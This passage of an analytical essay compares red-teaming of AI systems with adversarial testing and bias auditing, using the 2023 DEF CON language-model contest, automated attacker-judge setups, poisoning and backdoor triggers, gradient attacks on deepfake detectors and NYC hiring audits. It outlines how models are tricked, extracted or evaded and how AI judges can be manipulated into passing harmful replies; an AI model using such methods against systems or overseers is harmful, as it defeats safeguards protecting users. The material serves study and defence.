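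Sinha and colleagues make a strong argument for examining the system around the model. Parts that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and a system with a weak part can still be safe if something else limits the damage. For example, a fraud model that misses one payment in ten is less worrying if a person checks every large transfer. But a firm that sells the same face-matching model to 300 customers can't examine each one's buildings, cameras and guards. It can still have a team attack the model, and that should count as red-teaming even if the team never visits a site where the model is used.

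Finally, Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming is merely "performative" without a process for turning findings into improvements. Some evidence supports them. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led a developer to withhold a model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. But it would be odd to make this a condition of red-teaming, because even excellent work would then count only if the developer later acted on the findings. Some flaws also have no known fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can fool a classifier, but Sinha and colleagues say that researchers have made little progress in preventing it. The owner can add safeguards around the model, but these don't fix the model itself. Perhaps the most one can require is that the findings reach somebody who could act on them.

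Intent to find failure is therefore the only condition without a good counterexample, but it is too broad by itself because every software tester is looking for bugs. The definition comes closer to ordinary usage if the testers must also be free to choose their approach and ready to change it.

### The 2023 DEF CON contest

The best-known dispute over the word "red-teaming" concerned the Generative AI Red Team challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, described the event from notes researchers took there. Participants had access to eight language models, from developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and 21 preset challenges. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden, fake credit card number. Another was to make it claim a qualification, such as a therapist's licence, where the claim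 could do harm. The organisers scored the event like a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers win points for solving set problems.

More than 2,200 people took part in 50-minute slots, and some queued to go again. Each challenge drew over 1,000 submissions. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000, and over 1,000 of those succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real vulnerability.

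Some participants nevertheless denied that this was red-teaming, because the organisers had fixed the 21 failures in advance and nobody could discover a kind of failure the organisers hadn't thought of. That is a fair criticism of what the contest could discover, but it doesn't show that the contest wasn't red-teaming, since the same argument would disqualify the team at the bank vault. The organisers chose the goals, but participants found their own way to them and could try something else whenever a model refused. They were doing what a hired red team does on a smaller scale, with less time and no reason to look at the software around the models.

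Friedler and colleagues think red-teaming works better when everyone can agree that the team has found a flaw, and a leaked card number is ideal for that. But they also value finding unexpected failures, which a fixed list prevents. An organiser has to trade these two goals off against each other.

In the 2024 contest, by contrast, participants tested a single model and could report any behaviour that significantly departed from its model card, the document in which a developer states how a model should behave. They had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the bad result, since one strange reply might be chance. A team of judges assessed every report by hand and, according to CSET, worked nonstop through the weekend. This format would suit a classifier well. If the maker of a pedestrian detector states that it works at dusk, testers can look for any dusk scene in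 which it fails, without a list of scenes prepared beforehand.

### A stored test, a theft and a tabletop exercise

Suppose a bank runs a stored set of 5,000 invented fraudulent payments through its fraud model and counts how many go undetected. This is red-teaming on the broad account, and some products with that label work the same way. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources and related tools presents NVIDIA's Garak as typical of tools that give a language model a ready-made set of prompts. CSET warns that such tools may miss behaviour that appears only when a tester responds to the system, and that they become outdated unless a developer keeps adding new attacks.

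Nobody chooses anything during the bank's overnight run, so it fails the condition that held up best when combined with intent. A better name for the run is a regression test, which checks that old problems haven't come back. But if whoever invented the 5,000 payments did so by trying things on the model and building on whatever worked, that earlier work was red-teaming and the file is a record of it.

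Suppose a hired tester gets into the bank's storage and copies the fraud model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. This is red-teaming even though the tester never submits a payment and the model never makes a mistake, so defining red-teaming as making a model misbehave is too narrow. CSET notes that Google included model theft among its own red team's attacks. The theft also fits the security account, because a thief with a copy can test thousands of fake payments where the bank can't see the failures, and then submit only one that works.

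Attackers can also steal a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training an imitation on them. Testers who try this do use the model, but its answers can all be correct. In both cases, the failure is that the bank has lost control of something it meant to keep.

A tabletop exercise raises the opposite problem, because nobody touches the system. In a hypothetical example, two nurses, a doctor and an IT technician discuss a hospital model that scores emergency patients by urgency. Their scenario is set next January, when the tool has sent three people with heart attacks to the back of the queue, and they have to explain how it happened. One nurse suggests that colleagues have stopped overruling the score because they have to fill in a form each time. The technician remembers that the new monitors record a missing blood pressure as zero. The group then discovers that each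 department thought the other was checking the tool's errors.

In a pre-mortem, military and business red teams assume that a plan has failed and work out why. Singh and colleagues class it as a simulation, one of three established families of red-teaming methods. The others are alternative analysis, in which someone argues as strongly as possible for a different interpretation, and vulnerability probes, which test how a system actually fails under attack or in extreme conditions. NVIDIA also uses tabletop exercises in its AI red-teaming.

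The hospital's meeting is clearly a red-team exercise on the critical-thinking account, but not on the security account, because the scenario has no adversary. The American definition of 2023, though broad in other ways, doesn't fit comfortably either, because it requires a "testing effort" and the staff have made very good guesses without testing them. The technician can check in an afternoon whether a zero changes a patient's score, but until then the hospital doesn't know that its tool has that fault. It would be sensible to call the meeting a red-team exercise on the hospital's plans, but not to say that the hospital has red-teamed the model.

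### Attacker, target and judge

It seems reasonable to count an automated attack, like the one Microsoft's Azure Red Team ran on an image model, as red-teaming by the people who set it up, with the program as their tool. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "fundamentally a team exercise", which seems to exclude an attack that can run unattended. But the program adapts, and someone aimed it at the model hoping to find a failure. A person also has to decide which failures are worth looking for, a decision CSET thinks no automated framework can make.

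Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari describe three components that such attacks usually have. An attack model generates inputs to achieve an aim set by a human tester, the target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is a failure. In an adaptive attack, the result guides the next input. Srivastava and colleagues recommend older language models as attackers, because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful prompts, and the newest available models as judges, because judging requires understanding context.

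Srivastava and colleagues wrote this for generative systems. The roles carry over to other systems, but what fills them changes a good deal:

| | Chatbot | Spam filter | Parcel-picking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A language model that writes hostile prompts | A program that rewords spam | A person or simulator that moves parcels and lights |
| Target | The chatbot and its safeguards | The classifier, its threshold and the software that reads the email | The robot policy, camera and arm |
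| Judge | A language model or person that grades replies | A comparison with the known right answer, plus a check that the message is still spam | A sensor or observer that records drops and collisions |

When testers attack a spam filter, the judge has to check that the altered message is still spam, even if everyone agrees that the original was. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.5 and the original scores 0.92. The testers' program replaces "free" with "complimentary" and the score falls to 0.71. It breaks up a suspicious phrase and the score falls to 0.55. Then it deletes the link to the fake shop, the score falls to 0.38, and the filter delivers the message. But without the link, the message can't cheat anyone, so the filter was right to let it through.

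This can distort the main figure that such exercises report, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target. Suppose the program alters 200 spam messages and 60 get past the filter, an apparent success rate of 30%. A person then reads the 60 and finds that 15 are no longer spam, which leaves 45 real successes, or 22.5%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest assessing the judge as one would a classifier. In this example, its precision is 75%, because 45 of the 60 successes it reported were real. The other 15 are the judge's false positives, since the filter was right to let those messages through.

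A language model can be a worse judge than this. Eiras and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that modest changes in the style of a response shifted a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points, and that deliberate manipulation could make it pass every harmful response as safe. Of the 18 tools in CSET's survey that could run tests directly, more than half included AI judges, and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

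Tests of classifiers often avoid that weakness, because comparing a classifier's label with the correct one doesn't require a language model. But somebody has to know the correct label, and an automated attack may need one each time it alters the input. For a tumour detector, consulting a radiologist that often would be slow and expensive. A lender that tests its loan model with invented applicants has a harder problem, because an invented applicant will never repay a loan or default, so there is no outcome to check the model against.

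## How red-teaming differs from adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, a tester takes an input that a model labels correctly and looks for a change that makes the model mislabel it. The program that reworded spam in the earlier example did this. For images and other numerical inputs, researchers have turned the search into a mathematical problem so they can compare models. A red team may run the same search, but it also has to decide whether the search is worth running.

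### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Let x be an input, such as the list of colour values that make up an image, and let y be its correct label. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The tester looks for the change d that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a limit e:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

If the model mislabels x + d, x + d is an adversarial example. The bars around d stand for a measure of its size. For images, testers often use the largest change to any single colour value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each one change by up to 8 steps.

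Some researchers use the term "adversarial example" more broadly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether the attacker changed an ordinary input slightly, changed it heavily, or made a new one from scratch.

To illustrate how the search works, suppose a fraud model has only two inputs, the size of a payment and the age of the account, both converted to a common scale. It multiplies the first by 2 and the second by -1, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. It flags the payment if the score is above zero. A fraudulent payment with the values (1, 1) scores 2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the model correctly flags it.

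Suppose the tester can change each value by up to 0.2. To reduce the score, the tester lowers the payment size, which has a positive weight, and raises the account age, which has a negative weight. The new input is (0.8, 1.2) and its score is 1.6 - 1.2 - 0.5 = -0.1, so the model lets the payment through.

This change lowers the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, the most that any change within the limit can. If the limit were below 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17, no attacker who stayed within it could flip this payment's label.

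Small changes add up when a model has many inputs. If a model had 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, raising each input by 0.05 would raise the score by 0.5. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, which helps explain how a change too faint to notice can reverse a classifier's answer.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly under every change within the limit. In the fraud example, the model reliably catches a fraudulent payment at a limit of 0.2 only if the payment's original score is above 0.6. Suppose nine out of ten fraudulent payments score above zero but only four score above 0.6. The model's ordinary accuracy on these payments is then 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without the limit, because it equals ordinary accuracy when the limit is zero and can only fall as the limit grows.

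Finding the exact worst change is usually impractical for a neural network, so testers use approximate searches. Most of these follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the fraud model, the weights give this direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back if it exceeds the limit.

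An approximate search can miss a change that would have worked, so the robust accuracy that testers report may be too high, and it has often been far too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and described attacks that got round seven of them. Many defences had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks, without removing the adversarial examples.

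### Attacks in NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to the subject (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes three main families of attack on predictive AI. One is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to a deployed model.

In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. In one early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from these emails then flagged legitimate messages. Other poisoning affects only a few chosen cases, or plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally until an input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition models using sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

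The third family is attacks on privacy. An attacker might find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, reconstruct some of that data, or copy the model by studying its answers. Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks that tie up a system with inputs that take unusually long to process.

Attackers are also classified by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between.

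Hiding a model's weights may not protect it much. Suppose a black-box attacker can see the fraud model's scores. The original payment, (1, 1), scores 0.5. Raising only the first value to 1.1 gives 0.7, and raising only the second gives 0.4. From these three queries, the attacker can work out that the weights are 2 and -1. Attacking a real model takes many more queries, especially if it returns only a label, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000.

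An attacker who can't query the target can build adversarial examples against a similar model and hope they transfer to the target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, built images to fool each one, and tested those images on all the others. On average, 7% of the images transferred with one attack method and 20% with another.

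They then counted an image as a success if any version of it, from either method and any permitted source model, fooled the target. They excluded source models that shared the target's basic design or had been trained on all the fakes used to train the target. The success rate rose to 64%. That figure assumes an attacker who can try every version, whereas the averages are closer to what a single blind attempt would achieve. Which figure applies to a real detector depends on how many attempts its owner allows before blocking someone, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

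An adaptive attacker knows what defences are in place and designs the attack around them. Vassilev and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to test it against adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. They cite Tramèr and colleagues, who got round 13 defences with attacks tailored to them.

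The taxonomy is a useful list of ideas for a red team, but it is deliberately incomplete. It omits ordinary break-ins, which other cybersecurity guides cover, and failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy.

### A test of twenty deepfake detectors

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent large-scale adversarial test of twenty detectors that label an image as real or AI-generated.

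The researchers first measured the detectors' accuracy without any attack. The detectors dated from 2023 to 2026, and the ten image generators were released between December 2022 and May 2026. For each pairing of detector and generator, they used 100 real and 100 generated images, all cropped to the same size so that size couldn't reveal which were generated. Guessing would score 50%. They report that the best accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026.

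The detailed results don't fit that summary well. A detector called FerretNet scored 98% and 99.5% on the two generators from 2026, though it did no better than guessing on two older ones. The 76% matches the lowest score of a detector called D3, and every other detector scored lower than that on at least one generator. This is still bad news for a newspaper that doesn't know which generator an image might have come from, but it is weak evidence that detection has steadily become harder.

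The second test measured the detectors' accuracy under attack. The researchers took 1,000 real images and 1,000 generated ones, and used PGD with full access to each detector. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. They attacked only the images that a detector had labelled correctly, so its accuracy could only fall.

All twenty detectors fell below 2% accuracy, and twelve fell to zero. OmniAID, the most accurate before the attack, fell from 93.25% to zero. D3 held up best, but it labelled only 35 of the 2,000 images correctly, down from 1,678. Some of the others were already inaccurate before the attack. One had called almost everything real and recognised only one of 1,000 fakes, for an accuracy of nearly 49%.

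This second result is much firmer than the first, because finding adversarial examples shows that they exist, while finding none may only mean that the search was poor. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) make the same point about *RAID*, a public set of 216,000 altered images for testing such detectors. They argue that a detector that does badly on the set is not robust, but that one that does well may still fail against an attack designed for it. They built the images to fool seven detectors and found that the images also fooled others, including commercial ones whose workings they couldn't see. So full access makes it easier to attack a detector, but attackers can sometimes succeed without it.

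Hashmi and colleagues propose a different kind of detector. It certifies an image as authentic only if no known generator can closely reproduce it, and otherwise gives no verdict. They tested it against an attacker who generated 100 images, chose the most promising and then optimised a small change to it. Higher scores count as evidence of authenticity, and this attacker reached only 0.0154, below the certification threshold of 0.0365 (0.038 in a stricter version meant for use against attackers).

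But when Hashmi and colleagues added heavy random noise to generated images, the score reached 0.0366, just over the ordinary threshold. Adding noise took no skill, yet it raised the score more than the optimised attack did because it didn't have to stay within the 8/255 limit. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the kinds of attack they prepared for, and that nobody could list every screenshot, splice or merged image in advance.

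### What a red team can choose

In adversarial testing, someone decides beforehand which inputs to start from, which changes are allowed and how far those changes can go, and the test measures how a model performs within those limits. A red team also decides which attacks matter, and it can attack anything the system depends on, including its thresholds, the people who review its output and the supply of data it learns from.

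Suppose a company's phishing detector blocks any page that scores 0.8 or more, allows any page below 0.3 and sends the rest to human analysts. The analysts can check 300 pages a day and usually receive 250. An adversarial test that put the cut-off at 0.5 would count a phishing page with a score of 0.6 as caught. A red team might instead submit 400 such pages in one morning. The analysts would have 650 pages to check that day, and 350 would be left unchecked. If people can visit a page until an analyst has checked it, the attack has worked even though the detector scored none of the phishing pages below 0.3.

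The same team might discover that a manager had raised the lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 to reduce the analysts' workload, so pages scoring 0.25 now get through without review. It might also find that the company retrains the detector weekly on user reports, then open fake accounts to report phishing pages as harmless. Measuring the current model's robust accuracy would reveal neither problem.

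Sometimes a red team has to test how people interpret a correct answer. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend ongoing red-teaming of the tools that tell viewers where a picture came from. They want it to cover both technical attacks and "sociotechnical" ones, which exploit how people understand and trust these tools. They worry most about attacks that make a genuine picture look synthetic, or the reverse. For example, someone could use AI to retouch a patch of sky in a real photograph of a massacre. A tool would then correctly report that AI had modified the picture, and many viewers would conclude that the massacre was fake. A test that counts wrong labels would find no failure, because the tool's label was correct.

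Many people use "red-teaming" and "adversarial testing" as synonyms. An annex to the EU's AI Act lists red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, and the Texas statute mentions the two together without distinguishing them. Treating the terms as synonyms does little harm for chatbots, because people who test chatbots by hand rarely work within a numerical limit.

Red-teaming and adversarial testing also overlap. Microsoft's red team began with evasion attacks on classifiers, which researchers would call adversarial testing. Adaptation alone doesn't distinguish red-teaming, since projected gradient descent (PGD) also uses the result of each step to choose the next. But only the people running PGD can decide to stop altering pixels and try a screenshot instead, if their assignment allows it.

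The same program can be used for red-teaming or adversarial testing. A newspaper's testers are red-teaming if they attack its detector with PGD because they think that is how a forger would beat it, and are free to try something else. They are doing adversarial testing if they run PGD at 8/255 because every other detector in a published comparison faced the same attack, and changing it would spoil the comparison. The software and even the results could be identical in both cases, which makes the two hard to tell apart from the outside.

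Still, separating the terms is useful for classifiers. A bank that pays for red-teaming and receives a table of robust accuracies learns something about its model, but it may not learn how a thief would steal money.

### Do real attackers work like this?

The usual rules of adversarial testing have a more basic problem, according to Gilmer and colleagues, which is that they may not describe any real attacker. Gilmer's group looked at more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of them assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. The group then looked for a real product or system that someone would want to attack under those rules, with a change that nobody could distinguish from the original. They found no compelling example. (One of the group, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to introduce FGSM.)

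Attackers may have no reason to stay within a small distance of a randomly chosen input. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign or putting a bag on it would be easier than subtly altering it to fool self-driving cars, an example researchers often use to motivate their work. Either would work in any light and from any angle, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Malware writers create the whole program themselves and need only keep it working.

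The usual measures of the size of a change to an image also don't reliably predict whether people will notice it. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many colour values by a lot.

Limits can also allow changes that a real attacker couldn't make. In the two-number fraud model, the tester changed both the payment and the age of the account. A thief who has stolen one particular account can't make it older. Lowering the payment alone by 0.2 reduces the score only to 0.1, and the model still flags the payment.

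In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also studied the phishing pages described earlier, with their cropped images and stretched logos. These came from some 9,000 pages that a commercial detector could not confidently classify in July 2022 and left for human experts. Most of the 9,000 were unlike anything in the training data. In the smaller group they examined closely, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

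In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out the attackers' time, which may be their largest expense. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none included human effort.

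Apruzzese and colleagues also use Facebook's spam defences as an example. An attacker has to get through several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to prevent large numbers of attempts. The response isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that testers should model attacks on the whole system and include their cost, which is close to what a good red team already does.

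Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence from the phishing detector has a gap, however, because they examined pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was safe, so the experts would never have seen it. The incident database has a similar weakness, because a company that doesn't notice an attack can't report it. The researchers ended their slides for a 2023 conference with "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to their claim about whether real attackers compute gradients.

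Later work has added less than it might seem. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese's group for its claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It objects that some of the attacks would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted, and that academics carried out others without malice.

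Most confirmed attacks are crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures of someone else or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the company's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Biometric systems have their own standards for testing against this kind of attack.

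### The case for testing the worst case

Defenders of worst-case testing can accept nearly all of this. They want to learn how badly a model can fail, whether or not anyone has made it fail that way yet. A red team that imitates last year's phishing gangs will find the weaknesses those gangs know about, but attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, and software can make a difficult attack easy to carry out.

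A worst-case result can also give a system's owner assurance that a realistic test can't. If no change smaller than 0.17 can flip a payment's label, the owner doesn't need to guess which fraudsters will try. Such guarantees are available for simple models, and for some larger ones if the owner accepts lower accuracy or longer computing time. They hold only within the limit, so they don't protect against larger changes, such as a bag placed over a sign.

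The gradient may matter less than the slogan about real attackers suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as someone who runs much the same search but tries changes at random and keeps the best. On this view, the gradient saves the tester time, and anyone patient enough could find the same weakness by trial and error. That is plausible for a file that an attacker can test thousands of times in private, but less so for Facebook's spam filter, which is designed to prevent that many attempts.

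A study of chest X-rays suggests that the usual worst-case tests can also be too lenient. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used FGSM, PGD and a third standard method, all of which alter pixels directly, to attack classifiers that look for lung disease. They also used an image generator to redraw each X-ray, adjusting its text instruction until the classifier made a mistake. The redrawn images stayed closer to the originals than the pixel-altered ones did on three measures of visual similarity.

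Pal's group measured performance by the chance that a classifier scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, one of their three classifiers scored 0.756 on unaltered images. PGD, a conventional gradient attack, lowered this only to 0.745, so a hospital using only that test might have concluded that the classifier was fairly robust. The redrawn images lowered it to 0.565. Pal's group argues that tests based only on conventional gradient attacks may understate the clinical risk.

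The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. FGSM, a one-step attack, did slightly more damage to that classifier than PGD, which takes many steps. Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation when a model appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. The PGD attack may have had a smaller limit or poor settings, and a better one might have done more damage. Pal's own attack also follows gradients, through the part of the generator that reads the text, so the objection is really to judging an attack by how far it moves the pixels.

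Pal and colleagues did ask a clinician to read the redrawn X-rays, a check that pixel limits can't replace. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, so in nearly all of those cases the classifier had changed its answer without a medical reason. In a second experiment, with classifiers that detect many diseases at once, the reading stayed the same for only 73.8%. In the rest, the classifier's answer may have changed because the content had, as with the spam message that lost its link. They call the clinical evaluation initial and want several radiologists to repeat it.

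A hospital's red team would still have to ask who could carry out such an attack. Pal and colleagues suggest that someone might tamper with images in storage or on their way to the classifier, but they didn't test whether anyone could. An intruder with that access could also swap two patients' scans, which would fool the radiologist as well.

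## How red-teaming differs from bias auditing

A model can treat one group of people worse than another without anyone attacking it. The usual check is a bias audit, in which an auditor sorts the model's decisions by group and compares the results using a measure chosen beforehand. A red team can work from the same decisions, but it has to work out which comparison matters.

The word "audit" is not much more settled than "red-teaming". In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane complained that nobody had clearly defined an algorithmic audit, and warned that audits that sound rigorous can merely improve a company's reputation. "Bias audit" has a narrower meaning, especially in New York City, where the law specifies the calculations.

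### What a bias audit measures

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's members that a system selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose an employer's model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It selects 400 from group A (40%) and 380 from group B (38%), so group B's impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.40 = 0.95.

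American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on a group. It isn't the legal test for discrimination, but auditors rely on it heavily. The model's ratio of 0.95 is above this threshold. The model in the earlier example passed 50% of applicants under 50 and 25% of older ones, so its ratio is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

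An audit can also compare error rates, if the auditor knows what the right decisions were. Suppose that exactly half of each group could do the job:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 380 | 330 |
| Qualified, rejected | 120 | 170 |
| Unqualified, selected | 20 | 50 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 480 | 450 |

The impact ratio is still 0.95, but the model rejects 24% of the qualified applicants in group A and 34% of those in group B. The ratio stays high because the model also selects more unqualified applicants from group B. Like a lender, an employer can rarely draw up this table, because it has no results for the people it rejected.

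### Gender Shades

Error rates are easier to measure when the right answers are available, as they were in *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known outside audit of classifiers. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and broke down the results by gender and skin tone.

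All three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for that group was 34.7%, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The overall accuracy figures, which ranged from about 88% to 94%, did not show this gap.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, notes that a broader worry about facial analysis motivated the study, but that its researchers credit the narrow measure with getting the three companies to reduce the gap substantially. The effect may not have extended much beyond those companies. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women.

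Like a red team, Buolamwini and Gebru worked without the companies' help and suspected where the products would fail. But they treated every photograph alike and compared groups they had defined in advance. A red team might have started with the women the products mislabelled, then varied the lighting or hairstyle to find out what caused the errors.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Texas protects some companies that test their systems, but New York City requires testing for certain automated tools used in hiring or promotion. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

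If a tool selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The median is a poor cutoff for an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

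The law doesn't require auditors to look at age or disability, so an audit of the model that penalised long careers could be lawful and still miss the problem. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) uses "disparate impact" audits instead of the law's own term, because the law covers only one sort of bias and few characteristics. The law also sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.4 can satisfy the audit requirement by publishing that figure, though it may be liable under other laws.

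For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. Wright's group had earlier found that 96% of the 386 ratios in a sample of 13 reports were above 0.8. These results are less contradictory than they look, because the 96% is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

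An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some of the data were also doubtful. The law lets auditors use "test data" when they have too few real applicants, and one auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, so that audit couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people.

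The most common problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has a applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and there are x unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

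s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

In the hiring example, suppose another 200 applicants had not stated their group. If they all belonged to group B, its selection rate could be anything from 31.7% (380 ÷ 1,200), if none were selected, to 48.3% (580 ÷ 1,200), if all were. Since group A's rate is 40%, the true ratio could be between 0.79 and 1.21, and so could breach the four-fifths rule despite the reported 0.95. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which Gerchick's group acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

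It is hard to know how many employers comply. Gerchick's group found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright's group calls this situation "null compliance".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in 2025 Gerchick's group knew of no case in which the department had taken action. New York's State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which conducts such bias audits itself. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller concluded enforcement was "ineffective" and criticised how the department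 handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

Enforcement of Local Law 144 may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But stricter enforcement would mainly produce more audits using the same measures.

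### What pooled figures can hide

Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine data from different jobs, and even from different employers that use the same tool. This can make a biased tool look fair. The hiring example's totals could have come from two kinds of job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 500 | 280 of 500 | 1.40 |
| Finance jobs | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.50 |
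| All jobs | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real decisions. It covers about 4 million applications for about 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 11% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

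Sarah Bana, one of the study's co-authors, explained in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that earlier research had averaged across all of a vendor's positions. American employment law assesses adverse impact one position at a time, so an employer may be breaking the law even if an audit that pools positions finds no adverse impact. Bana thinks the employer, not the vendor, bears the legal risk.

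An auditor can fix this problem by reporting each position separately. This would still be auditing, not red-teaming, because it only adds another comparison that someone thought of beforehand.

### A red team tests the hiring model

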